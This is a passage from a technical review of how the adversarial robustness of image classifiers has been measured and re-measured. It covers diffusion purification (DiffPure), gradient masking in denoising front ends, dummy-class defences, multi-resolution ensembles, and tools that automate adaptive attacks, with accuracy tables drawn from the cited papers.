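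The standard test lets the attacker see CLIP but not the defence. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) argues that this is realistic because the attacker can download CLIP but may not know what a service has added to it. This threat model is legitimate if the designers state it, but it is much weaker than RobustBench's.

Jang, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *T-VSS*, measured the difference for three defences, including their own. In per cent, the accuracies on a set of flower pictures were:

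| Defence | What it optimises | AutoAttack | Attack through the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-TPT | the captions | 39.2 | 0.0 |
| TTP | padding around the picture | 26.7 | 0.9 |
| T-VSS | the picture's internal features | 45.1 | 4.0 |

The attack in the last column differentiates through the loop and the random copies of the picture that these defences use. It runs the defence only once per step, so averaging over more runs at each step might lower the figures further. The results also depend on the network and the attacker's limit. On a different version of CLIP, which Jang and colleagues attack at only 1/255 in their standard tests, T-VSS kept 40.1% against the attack through the defence.

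In *ATAC*, Su and Balogh (2025) found a similar drop for the test-time counterattack, a defence that uses PGD to push a picture's internal features away from where the attacker left them. The counterattack's accuracy on pictures of pets was 24.64% under an ordinary attack on CLIP and 0.00% under an attack designed for the counterattack. Their own defence, which corrects the features in one step, fell from 87.46% to 10.83% on the same pictures.

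Su and Balogh also report that, on a set of food pictures, their defence was right on 82.87% of clean pictures and 96.11% of attacked ones. The second figure can't be a robust accuracy, because an attacker would have caused more errors by leaving the pictures alone. Su and Balogh attribute it to the attack, which moves a picture directly away from its true class and so reveals which direction leads back to it. When they used attacks aimed at a chosen wrong class, average accuracy on six other datasets fell from 81.36% to 35.44%.

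*ReACT-CLIP* (2026) identifies another source of such figures, which it calls label leakage. If evaluators also attack pictures that CLIP already gets wrong, a defence that reverses the attacker's movement can move some of them into the correct class, and the evaluation counts these as restored even though CLIP had never classified them correctly. *ReACT-CLIP* found this inflation in the results of two earlier defences and retested all its comparisons using only pictures that undefended CLIP gets right. This corrects the scoring, but the attacker still doesn't know about the defence.

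## Diffusion purification and how its robustness was re-measured, 2022 to 2026

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove noise from pictures. It can generate a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, or clean an existing picture by starting from a noisy copy of it. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) used this cleaning process in a defence called DiffPure and reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. Later evaluations lowered that figure to about 46%, mostly by changing how the attack computes its gradient.

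### Add noise, remove it, classify

DiffPure starts by mixing the picture x, which an attacker may have altered, with random noise ε:

x_noisy = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

The number a sets how much of the picture remains. At DiffPure's CIFAR-10 setting, a is about 0.9, so the picture keeps 95% of its strength and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. Diffusion models usually scale colours from −1 to 1, so this standard deviation equals about 41 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, or five times the attacker's limit.

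The defence then removes the noise in 100 small steps. In each one, a network s estimates the direction in which the picture becomes more probable at the current noise level, and the defence moves that way and adds a little fresh noise z:

x₍ₜ₋₁₎ = (xₜ + β · s(xₜ, t)) / √(1 − β) + σ · z

Here β and σ are small numbers that depend on the step. An ordinary classifier labels the result. Neither the classifier nor the diffusion model is trained on adversarial examples, so a designer can put DiffPure in front of an existing network.

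The noise has to be strong enough to mask the attacker's change but weak enough to preserve the subject of the picture. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of noisy clean pictures and noisy attacked pictures become more alike as the noise grows. They also bound the distance between the purified picture and the clean original. That bound is smallest when the defence adds no noise, where it equals the size of the attacker's change, so it can't show that purification removes the change. The evidence for DiffPure's robustness therefore comes from testing it against attacks.

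DiffPure breaks RobustBench's determinism rule because it draws noise at the start and again at every step. It also conflicts with the rule against optimisation loops, although that term fits only loosely because the 100 steps don't minimise an explicit loss. Each step still moves the image towards more probable ones, and an attacker has to differentiate through all 100.

### The adjoint method and the first score

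Backpropagation through 100 passes of a large network needs more memory than most graphics cards have. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method instead. It treats denoising as a differential equation and solves a second equation in the opposite direction, from the purified picture back to the noisy one. Solving it recomputes the picture and the gradient together, so the attack stores no intermediate results and its memory use stays constant.

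The recomputed route is only as accurate as the numerical solver. Suppose each denoising step shrinks a value by 10%, and the solver reverses this by increasing it by 10%. One step there and back gives 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 instead of 1. Over 100 steps the product falls to 0.37, so the attack computes its gradient for an image the defence never produced. Nie and colleagues checked for such errors and found that making the steps a tenth as long barely changed the robust accuracy.

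With these gradients they ran AutoAttack in both its standard and randomised modes on 512 test images, with 20 draws per step in the randomised mode, and reported the lower result. This was a more serious test than most designers of earlier purifiers had run on their own defences. The best adversarially trained network of the same size, among those trained without extra data, scored 65.24%, more than five percentage points below DiffPure.

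### Why the identity function is a poor stand-in

The usual attack on purifiers was BPDA with the identity function. It had reduced PixelDefend to 9%, but it left DiffPure with 81.40%.

BPDA that treats the purifier as the identity function when computing gradients works if the purifier returns roughly the picture it receives. DiffPure doesn't return roughly the same picture, even when the input is clean, because the added noise obscures the fine detail and the denoiser generates new detail in its place. With a 70-layer classifier, purification lowers clean accuracy from about 97% to about 90%.

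A simplified case shows how this misleads the attack. Suppose that pictures vary along each direction according to a normal distribution with variance v, and that the denoiser is perfect. The purifier then passes on this fraction of any change to its input:

a·v / (a·v + 1 − a)

With a = 0.9, the purifier passes on 90% of a change along a direction in which pictures vary a lot (v = 1), but about 2% along a direction in which they hardly vary (v = 0.0025). The identity function, which the attack uses in place of the purifier when computing gradients, has a derivative of 1 in both directions, so the attack uses much of its allowance on fine patterns that the purifier removes.

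### A shorter purifier for the attacker

A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) used this to craft adversarial images against a 20-step version of DiffPure, which they called a surrogate process. Ordinary backpropagation through 20 steps just fits in 40 gigabytes of memory. They then tested the images on the full 100-step defence.

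Changing only the source of the gradient in a PGD attack with 200 steps and 20 draws per step lowered accuracy from 74.38% with adjoint gradients to 46.84% with surrogate gradients. The surrogate has to be reasonably close to the real purifier, since one with only four steps lowered accuracy only to 62.93%.

In a second comparison, Lee and Kim tested a version of DiffPure that denoises deterministically in ten steps, few enough for exact backpropagation. Accuracy under attack was 35.96% with exact gradients and 70.47% with adjoint gradients, a difference of more than 34 points due to the adjoint method alone. Adjoint gradients had also overstated the robustness of the stable neural ODE from the previous section. Its accuracy was 57.76% with adjoint gradients but 49.28% with direct ones, which is lower than the 53.69% of the same network without the defence.

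Even with surrogate gradients, AutoAttack left DiffPure with 63.60% accuracy. Part of the difference from PGD may come from the number of steps, since AutoAttack took 100 and PGD took 200. AutoAttack also normally stops attacking an image after the first misclassification, which makes it poorly suited to evaluating a randomised defence.

### Exact gradients at the price of time

*DiffAttack* (Mintong Kang, Song and Li, 2023) computed the exact gradient with less memory by running the purifier once and storing only the image after each step. It then worked backwards, rerunning one step at a time from its stored image, backpropagating through it and discarding the intermediate values before moving to the next. For 20 steps and 16 images, this reduced memory use from 38.8 to 2.8 gigabytes and took almost exactly the same time.

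They also added a second loss, because the gradient of the classification loss has to travel through the whole chain and may vanish or explode on the way. The extra term is the average distance between each noisy picture on the way up and the corresponding picture on the way down:

L = L_class + average of d(xₜ, x′ₜ) over sampled steps t

Raising the extra loss term makes the purifier reconstruct the picture badly. The classifier may still label a badly reconstructed picture correctly, so the term isn't consistent in the sense Tramèr and colleagues used, and Kang and colleagues warn that giving it too much weight can outweigh the classification loss. Their attack used AutoAttack's framework but kept attacking each picture after its first misclassification. It reduced accuracy to 46.88% with a 28-layer classifier and 45.31% with a 70-layer one.

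Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, dropped the extra loss and used plain PGD with gradient checkpointing, which stores a few intermediate results and recomputes the rest. Accuracy fell to 45.83%. Doubling the number of draws gave 45.64%, and doubling the number of steps gave 46.16%, so more computation of the same kind no longer helped. An earlier test by Chen and colleagues also used checkpointing but found 53.52%. Li and colleagues attribute the higher figure to too few steps or draws.

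Li and colleagues used 200 attack steps, 20 draws and 100 denoising steps, so they had to run the denoising network 400,000 times for each picture.

### The figures side by side

All evaluations in the table use 512 CIFAR-10 test images and allow changes of up to 8/255. Rows with the same letter have the same classifier size, attack type, number of steps and number of draws, so they differ mainly in the gradient. A dash marks a row with no match.

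| Evaluation | Gradient | Attack | Steps | Draws | Classifier | Accuracy left (%) | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | identity | BPDA | 100 | 20 | 28 layers | 81.45 | – |
| Nie and colleagues | adjoint | AutoAttack | 100 | 20 | 28 layers | 70.64 | A |
| Lee and Kim | surrogate | AutoAttack | 100 | 20 | 28 layers | 63.60 | A |
| Lee and Kim | adjoint | PGD | 200 | 20 | 28 layers | 74.38 | B |
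| Lee and Kim | surrogate | PGD | 200 | 20 | 28 layers | 46.84 | B |
| Lee and Kim | surrogate | PGD | 200 | 20 | 70 layers | 51.13 | C |
| Li and colleagues | full, checkpointed | PGD | 200 | 20 | 70 layers | 45.83 | C |
| Li and colleagues | full, checkpointed | PGD | 200 | 40 | 70 layers | 45.64 | – |
| Li and colleagues | full, checkpointed | PGD | 400 | 20 | 70 layers | 46.16 | – |
| Kang and colleagues | full, by segments | Auto-PGD with extra loss | 100 | 20 | 28 layers | 46.88 | – |
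| Kang and colleagues | full, by segments | Auto-PGD with extra loss | 100 | 20 | 70 layers | 45.31 | – |

Group B is the cleanest comparison because it is the only group whose results all come from one team. The teams within groups A and C may have sampled different test images. With 512 images, a score near 46% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the five full-gradient results can't be ranked against one another or against the 46.84% from the surrogate.

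Their agreement is fairly good evidence that better gradients alone won't lower DiffPure's measured robust accuracy much further. It is weaker evidence about the true robust accuracy, because all of these attacks increase a loss in small gradient steps and could miss the same adversarial examples. Another reason for some caution is that a closely related purifier with a different denoising network kept 54.69% and 59.38% robust accuracy on the two classifiers when Kang and colleagues attacked it. Either that network is harder to attack or their method worked less well on it.

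### What the long loop and the randomness contributed

In the original paper, Nie and colleagues replaced the random denoising steps with deterministic ones, and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. The attack may simply have worked better without randomness, but they took the drop as a sign that randomness protects the classifier.

The later measurements support the second reading. With full gradients, Li and colleagues found 45.83% for random denoising and 41.21% for a deterministic method called DDIM, so an advantage of 31 points had shrunk to less than five. (DDIM still starts from a randomly noised picture.)

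The number of denoising steps also had little effect on accuracy. With DDIM, the defence had 41.21% robust accuracy after 100 steps and 41.41% after one, while clean accuracy fell from 93.50% to 91.80%. A defender can therefore drop 99 of the 100 steps with little loss of accuracy, and attacking the shorter version takes about a hundredth of the computation.

When Li and colleagues increased the amount of noise by 50%, using five DDIM steps, robust accuracy rose from 42.16% to 49.02% and clean accuracy fell from 92.38% to 87.89%.

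Poor gradients had also hidden a design mistake in GDMP, a variant of DiffPure that runs the purifier four times and keeps guiding the result back towards the input to preserve its content. Under BPDA, Lee and Kim measured about 75% accuracy with and without this guidance. Under attacks using surrogate gradients, accuracy was 38.44% without guidance, 24.06% with the original kind and 6.88% with another kind, which had the highest clean accuracy of the three. Staying close to the input is a doubtful goal for a purifier because the input contains the attacker's change.

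### Exact-gradient tools and the 0% figure

Checkpointing gives exact gradients only if the second run of each step repeats the first. The denoiser draws noise at every step, so the attack has to save and reuse either those draws or the state of the random number generator. Otherwise the gradient mixes two different denoising paths. The DiffBreak toolkit of Kassis and colleagues and the MEFA framework of 2026 both aim to give evaluators reliable full gradients.

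Kassis and colleagues also report an accuracy of 0% for diffusion purification. This figure doesn't belong in the table because it comes from a low-frequency attack, which makes broad, smooth changes that can alter individual pixels by more than 8/255. The result counts against the expectation that purification would stop every change a person would overlook, but it doesn't measure robustness within the l-infinity ball. Similarly, an adversarially trained network's failure under larger changes doesn't refute its score at 8/255.

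### What survives, and for which attackers

An accuracy of 46% is an achievement for a defence without adversarial training, since Li and colleagues found that the 70-layer classifier alone had 0%. But the best adversarially trained network in their comparison kept 70.72% under AutoAttack at 8/255, so purification no longer has the lead reported in 2022.

The order reverses when the attacker uses a kind of change that adversarial training didn't prepare for:

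| Defence, 70-layer classifier | l-infinity, 8/255 | l1, 12 | l2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 70.72 | 8.48 | 28.98 |
| DiffPure, five DDIM steps | 42.2 | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| ADBM, five DDIM steps | 47.7 | 49.6 | 63.3 |

The l1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so it allows large changes to a few pixels. Li and colleagues tested the defence in the first row with AutoAttack and the purifiers with their own PGD attack, which is reasonable because each attack is the stronger one for that kind of defence. A modestly better attack would not close the gaps in the last two columns. A defender who doesn't know which changes to expect has a good reason to consider purification.

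DiffPure's denoiser is trained only on clean pictures with noise added, but a noisy attacked picture still contains a trace of the attack. Li and colleagues therefore train the denoiser in their purifier, ADBM, to start from noisy attacked pictures and end at clean ones, with the weight of the attacker's change falling to zero along the way. They generate the training attacks with three-step PGD on the classifier. ADBM gained 5.5 points over DiffPure at 8/255, with a standard deviation of about two points on each figure. Li and colleagues attacked both purifiers with full gradients, 200 steps and 20 draws.

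Lee and Kim tested their own purifier less thoroughly. It cleans each image in eight rounds, starting with gentle ones, and averages over ten runs. They report 55.82% robust accuracy with the 28-layer classifier, nine points more than DiffPure. One run takes 470 denoising steps, but the surrogate in their strongest attack used only seven. The five other surrogates they tried produced weaker attacks, but a short surrogate had also made DiffPure look too strong. The 55.82% needs to be tested with checkpointed gradients before it is compared with the 46%.

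Purification also doesn't combine well with adversarial training. Nie and colleagues had reported that the two together were more robust than either alone. Lee and Kim put a five-step purifier in front of an adversarially trained network with 69.03% accuracy under PGD, and accuracy fell to 58.24%. Doubling the number of noising steps lowered it further, to 52.97%.

Purifiers do very well against attackers who see only the model's outputs. On pictures of house numbers, DiffPure kept 91% to 93% accuracy under three query attacks and a transfer attack, compared with 93.93% on clean pictures. This is useful if attackers really have no other access to the model. However, these black-box attacks can't check the white-box score, because they barely lower the accuracy of a defence that gradient attacks often beat.

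### Blocking the gradient in software

Since so much depends on the gradient, a designer might use in-place operations to stop the attacker from computing it. These operations overwrite stored values, and backpropagation fails if it needs one of the old values.

This changes the program but not the function it computes. An attacker with white-box access can rewrite the code to store each result in a new variable, then backpropagate as before. The adversarial examples are the same because the purifier returns the same images. If some step really had no derivative, the attacker could use BPDA with a shorter diffusion process as the stand-in, which matches the purifier far better than the identity function does.

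The stand-in doesn't have to denoise in the same way as the purifier under attack. Lee and Kim attacked a purifier with random denoising steps. Its accuracy was 46.68% when they used gradients from a deterministic purifier and 44.77% when they used gradients from one with random steps, so blocking the exact gradient would have raised accuracy under this attack by about two points.

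## Defences that obey the rules and still mislead the suite

RobustBench's three rules exclude DiffPure and many other defences whose scores collapsed under better attacks, but they admitted k-Winners-Take-All, which replaces ReLU with an unusual function. AutoAttack has also overestimated the robustness of later defences that have no such function, including one that uses only standard components.

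### A denoiser trained for one epoch or less

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary image classifier. The denoiser has standard convolutional layers and a skip connection around them, so it returns the picture plus a correction r:

f(x) = x + r(x)

The classifier h then labels f(x).

They trained this combination adversarially but froze the classifier, so only the front end could change. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each update, was around 10⁻⁶. Training lasted at most one epoch (one pass through the images), whereas strong adversarial training on CIFAR-10 takes dozens. The front end stayed close to the identity function. This recipe never failed in their tests, which covered CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and several kinds of classifier.

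The resulting model obeys all three rules. It is deterministic, has no optimisation loop, and is differentiable throughout. These are the accuracies on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures at radius 8/255, in per cent:

| Attack | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 with front end | Vision transformer with front end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 91 | 97 |
| PGD, 50 steps, 5 starts | 0 | 88 | 96 |
| Auto-PGD and FAB | not run | 75 | 85 |
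| Square Attack | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| BPDA | not run | 0 | 0 |

Boytsov and colleagues used an even simpler version of the BPDA attack than the usual one. They took the classifier's gradient at x instead of at the cleaned picture f(x), which left the front end out of the gradient calculation. That shortcut had worked badly against two of the 2018 defences, but it worked here because x and f(x) are almost the same picture. The attack succeeded with ten steps and five random starts.

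Square Attack alone would have given AutoAttack roughly the right robust accuracy for both CIFAR-10 models. It did less well on ImageNet at radius 4/255, where it left the vision transformer with 21% accuracy, while BPDA reduced it to 0%.

The overestimate was larger when the frozen classifier had been adversarially trained. With a classifier trained at radius 2/255, the full model had 95.2% clean accuracy. AutoAttack's three gradient attacks together reduced this only to 92.4%, and Square Attack then reduced it to 41.0%. Accuracy was 15.2% under a transfer attack, which ran Auto-PGD on the classifier alone and passed the resulting adversarial examples to the full model. With a classifier trained at 8/255, accuracy was 60.8% under the full suite and 43.6% under the transfer attack.

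### Non-zero and useful gradients

Boytsov and colleagues attribute these results to gradient masking for three reasons. Accuracy under attack fell slowly as the limit grew and didn't reach zero even when the attacker could change every pixel to any value. Black-box attacks did better than gradient attacks, whereas on ordinary adversarially trained networks, PGD with estimated gradients did worse than PGD with exact gradients. Finally, attacks that bypassed the front end succeeded.

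They also checked the gradients for numerical faults. No gradient value was infinite or undefined, and only 10% to 30% were smaller than 0.01, about the same as in a network without a front end. The defended model's gradients did have more extreme values, by one or two orders of magnitude.

A front end can change a picture very little and still change the gradient a great deal. Suppose a classifier's loss rises steadily with the value of one pixel, and the front end replaces the pixel value x with

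f(x) = x + 0.001 · sin(50,000x)

The front end never changes a pixel by more than 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. But its derivative is 1 + 50 · cos(50,000x), which swings between −49 and 51 and is negative for about 49% of pixel values, so PGD would move the pixel the wrong way almost half the time. An attacker who ignores the front end treats the slope as 1 everywhere and moves the pixel the right way every time. Square Attack also works, because a change of 8/255 is about 30 times the height of the ripple.

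The skip connection contributes the 1 in this derivative. Designers use skip connections to keep gradients from vanishing in deep networks, but these connections don't ensure that a full step along the gradient increases the loss.

Training may have produced such a pattern because it had few other ways to lower the loss. The frozen ResNet-18 had no robustness, and a front end that barely changes the picture can't remove the attacker's changes, but it can make the PGD attack used in training fail. Carlini notes in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* that single-step adversarial training can have the same outcome. This explanation fits the measurements, but Boytsov and colleagues document the effect without isolating its cause.

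RobustBench's gradient rule requires a non-zero gradient, which software can check on any picture. But an attack needs a gradient that leads towards an adversarial example when followed in steps of realistic size. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) likewise defines gradient masking by whether the local gradient usefully aligns with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. This alignment is much harder to check, because the tester doesn't know where those examples are.

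### Three models and a random choice

Boytsov and colleagues then combined three models with front ends into a random ensemble, which picks one of the three each time it classifies a picture or computes a gradient. This breaks the determinism rule, but AutoAttack still runs on such a model, and the three researchers had run it themselves without knowing that it could fail. A model can also become random by accident. Some networks switch off random units during training, and they keep doing so during testing if the programmer forgets to leave training mode.

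The random choice of network interferes with Square Attack's comparisons between queries, and the front ends mislead PGD. On CIFAR-10, choosing at random among three ordinary ResNet-18 networks without front ends kept 76% accuracy under Square Attack but only 2% under PGD. With front ends, accuracy was 74% under Square Attack and 89% under PGD, but BPDA reduced it to 3%.

The most extreme result came from an ensemble of classifiers adversarially trained at radius 2/255. Its accuracy was 94.4% on clean images and 90.8% after Auto-PGD with averaged gradients and Square Attack, but it fell to 18.2% on adversarial examples transferred from the classifiers without their front ends. Each figure comes from 500 images and has a margin of error of three or four points, far too small to explain the difference.

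Randomness alone doesn't account for AutoAttack's failure. Boytsov and colleagues also built random ensembles from three different architectures, without front ends. These kept 64% to 67% accuracy under ordinary PGD but 29% to 47% under AutoAttack, slightly below the individual models' average accuracy under PGD. Averaging gradients over random draws worked because each model's gradient was useful. If the individual gradients are misleading, more draws only make the estimate of their average more accurate.

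### Extra classes that absorb the attack

A fixed suite can also fail when it follows the gradient correctly but maximises the wrong quantity. Tramèr and colleagues encountered this problem of inconsistent losses in 2020, and it arises again in defences with dummy classes.

In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) wanted to limit how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. They found that up to 40% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 fooled the network, whichever of four adversarial training methods it was trained with. They concluded that requiring a network to put an attacked image of a frog in the same class as a clean one may be too strict. Their method, DUCAT, gives each real class a dummy partner, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs. During training, clean frog images are labelled mainly "frog" and attacked ones mainly "dummy frog", with some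 weight on the other class of the pair. When the trained network answers "dummy frog", a few lines of code change that to "frog".

DUCAT is deterministic, has no loop and has ordinary gradients. But suppose that the attacker can reach either of two altered pictures of a frog:

| | Frog | Dummy frog | Truck | Dummy truck | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | frog |
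| Picture A | 3 | 8 | 2 | 1 | frog |
| Picture B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | truck |

A standard attack computes the difference between the "frog" score and the highest other score. This difference is 5 for A and 2 for B, so the attack selects A, which the defence still labels correctly.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, state the correct condition for success. With K real classes, and with class y + K as the dummy partner of the true class y, the attack succeeds only if

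max(z_y, z₍y+K₎) < highest score outside this pair

Their loss therefore pushes down both scores in the pair:

α · CE(y) + (1 − α) · CE(y + K), where α = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · (z_y − z₍y+K₎)))

CE is the cross-entropy loss for the class in brackets. Before computing it, the attack divides all the scores by the gap between the two highest, which avoids the rounding problem of very large scores. The weight α gives more weight to whichever class has the higher score. With c = 2, about the best value found for one of the defences, equal scores get equal weight. If "dummy frog" leads "frog" by one point, it gets 88% of the weight.

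They tested DUCAT with three underlying methods of adversarial training, at radius 8/255. The last column adds attacks aimed at particular wrong classes and uses 1,000 steps instead of 100:

| Data | Training method | Clean | AutoAttack | DAWA | DAWA with targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 88.81 | 58.61 | 32.01 | 29.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 80.65 | 50.18 | 40.65 | 39.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | Consistency | 89.51 | 57.18 | 34.04 | 31.32 |
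| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 70.71 | 25.20 | 16.56 | 10.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | MART | 56.73 | 27.44 | 20.92 | 17.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | Consistency | 72.29 | 25.66 | 19.16 | 14.21 |

A chart in the same paper gives 56.80% and 26.42% for the first defence instead of 58.61% and 29.52%, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is about 30 points either way. On CIFAR-10, the two versions with the highest clean accuracy had the lowest robust accuracy, a trade-off that DUCAT's designers had claimed to ease.

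The failure depends partly on how testers connect AutoAttack to the defence. The high scores make sense only if the testers turned dummy answers back into real ones before counting errors. Otherwise, picture A would have counted as a successful attack. But if AutoAttack itself received the 20 raw scores, it would have stopped at picture A without running its remaining attacks on that frog.

A tester could instead give AutoAttack ten scores, one for each real class, using the higher of that class's score and its dummy partner's. The final labels would stay the same, and AutoAttack's DLR loss would become positive only when the defence makes a mistake. Yu and colleagues don't include this test in their comparison. It might be somewhat weaker than their attack, because they found that gradually weighting the two scores worked better than switching abruptly between them. Still, much of the 30-point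 gap may come from which outputs AutoAttack is given rather than from its four attacks, and a person has to read the defence to choose those outputs.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

The Google DeepMind defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) combined several of these difficulties. It makes copies of each picture at four resolutions, from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, and randomly changes each copy's position, contrast and colour and adds noise. One network receives all the copies together. Small classifiers attached to its intermediate layers each give class scores, and a function called CrossMax combines them.

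"Ensemble everything everywhere" reported accuracy under AutoAttack's randomised mode of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, without adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 figure came from only 128 images, so its standard error is about four percentage points. As further evidence, the paper showed that attacks on the model produced changes people could interpret, such as features of the attacker's target class.

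The random changes break the determinism rule, so RobustBench would exclude this defence. But CrossMax is deterministic and can hinder an attack even without them. It first shifts each layer's scores so that the layer's highest score is 0. Then it shifts each class's scores so that the class's highest score across layers is 0. The output for each class is its third-highest score.

Suppose five layers give "truck" the shifted scores 0, −1, −2, −3 and −6. The output is the third-highest score, −2. If the attack raises that score to −0.5, another layer's −1 becomes the third-highest, so the output rises only to −1. To raise it further, the attacker has to start again on another layer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this "cat-and-mouse-like setup" to make the ensemble hard to fool.

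Zhang and colleagues, a team that included Tramèr, Carlini, Croce and Hein, retrained the defence with the published code and attacked it at radius 8/255. They built their adversarial examples on a version that takes the plain average of the layers' scores, then tested them on the real defence. The table shows the average accuracy over ten runs on 100 pictures as they added each technique:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
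|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Built on the version without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Averaging over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More steps and draws, different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best result, including an adapted Auto-PGD | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Removing CrossMax from the gradient calculation made the biggest single difference on CIFAR-10. Changes that people can interpret turned out to be poor evidence of robustness, as had ME-Net's meaningful-looking gradients.

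The first version of this re-evaluation was wrong. Its attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's image instead of the original. The changes could therefore reach 160/255, and the reported accuracy was close to zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes how Fort found the error. Zhang and colleagues corrected it and now save the finished images and test them with a separate program.

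Fort also reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence under properly limited attacks, which doesn't contradict the 13.6% for the published version. He adds that some successful attacks change what people see, and describes a lecture audience that took an altered picture of a house for a road and an altered picture of the sea for a mountain. If the attacks do change what people see, the model's answers on those pictures shouldn't count as errors. But two pictures, shown with a short list of possible answers, are weak evidence that this happens often.

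### What the automatic warnings would catch

AutoAttack's warnings would treat these defences differently. The accuracies below are for CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Defence | Rules | Likely warning | Suite | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front end, classifier trained at 2/255 | obeys all three | Square Attack beats gradient attacks | 41.0 | 15.2 |
| Random ensemble of three such models | breaks determinism | outputs vary | 90.8 | 18.2 |
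| DUCAT with PGD training | obeys all three | none | 58.61 | 29.52 |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | breaks determinism | outputs vary | 61.8 | 10.9 |

The warning for the single front-end model would be hard to dismiss, since Square Attack lowered the model's accuracy by 51 points and the warning threshold is 0.2. It would give the tester a reason to look for a better attack, but it would not show that the true accuracy is below 16%.

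For the random ensemble, AutoAttack prints a message that Boytsov and colleagues call easy to miss, and recommends its randomised mode. That mode leaves out Square Attack, so a tester who uses it can't get the warning that depends on that attack. When Boytsov and colleagues ran Square Attack anyway, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.8%. The drop is above the threshold, but it is only eight pictures out of 500, which a tester could easily attribute to chance. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also used the recommended mode, and the score they reported was still far too high.

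DUCAT would probably trigger no warning, because its outputs don't vary between runs, its gradients aren't zero, and it computes no gradients while classifying. Square Attack has no advantage over the gradient attacks, because its loss also rewards a move into the dummy class. One of the manual checks from 2019, an attack at radius 0.5, might still expose the problem. If many attacked frog images are classified as "dummy frog" even at that radius, the attack must be optimising the wrong objective.

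## Attempts to automate adaptive attacks, 2021 to 2026

Someone had to read how DUCAT works to see that an attack on it must lower two scores at once. But most handwritten attacks combine existing parts, such as BPDA, EOT and one of a few loss functions, and a program can try combinations much faster than a person. Since 2021, researchers have built programs that search for attacks, programs that look for faults in an evaluation, and agents that write attack code.

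### Searching a library of attack parts

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, presented a tool called Adaptive AutoAttack. They went through existing adaptive attacks, including the thirteen by Tramèr and colleagues, and sorted their techniques into a library with three parts:

1. Eight basic attacks, from the single-step Fast Gradient Sign Method to Auto-PGD, FAB and Square Attack, with settings such as the number of steps, restarts and EOT draws.
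2. Changes to the network that make it easier to attack.
3. Losses, which can be targeted or untargeted, use raw scores or probabilities, or copy the scores of a clean picture from another class.

The second part deals with the masking that AutoAttack can't repair. The tool can delete any layer whose output has the same dimensions as its input. For example, if a defence converts its scores into probabilities before returning them, the tool can remove that conversion and recover the raw scores that the DLR loss needs. It can also apply BPDA to a layer, using the identity function or one of two small convolutional networks that it trains to imitate the layer. The tool uses the altered network only to find candidate pictures, which it then tests on the real defence.

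The search has two stages. In the first, the tool runs Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss on every version of the network that BPDA or layer removal can produce, and keeps the version that gives the best attack. In the second, it looks for a sequence of attacks on that version. It tries many attack settings on a small sample of images, using a statistical model to choose new settings based on the results so far. It keeps the best quarter of these attacks, retests them on a sample twice as large, and repeats this until one remains. Then it sets aside the images that this attack broke and searches for another attack on the rest.

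Yao and colleagues tested their tool on 24 defences. On ten, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack did. On the other 14, its attacks were about as strong as AutoAttack's or slightly stronger. They kept old, weak attacks in its library because a weak attack sometimes evades a detector that would catch a strong one.

The tool tunes its attack to each defence, but people still decide what goes into the library. A researcher would have to add a loss suited to DUCAT, for example, before the search could find it. The stand-ins are also limited, as the attacks on BaRT and DiffPure showed. Because the first stage uses only one attack, it could reject a network change that would have helped with a different loss.

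Yao and colleagues say that fully automated techniques cannot produce truly new attacks, and that the tool takes over the trial and error that experts do by hand. Much of the work of Tramèr and colleagues was this kind of trial and error. For example, they broke the group of disagreeing networks mainly by changing the step size and the number of steps.

### Building a better fixed suite

In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) automated the choice of which attacks go into a suite and how many steps each one gets. Their method, AutoAE, starts with an empty suite and repeatedly adds the attack that breaks the most additional pictures per step.

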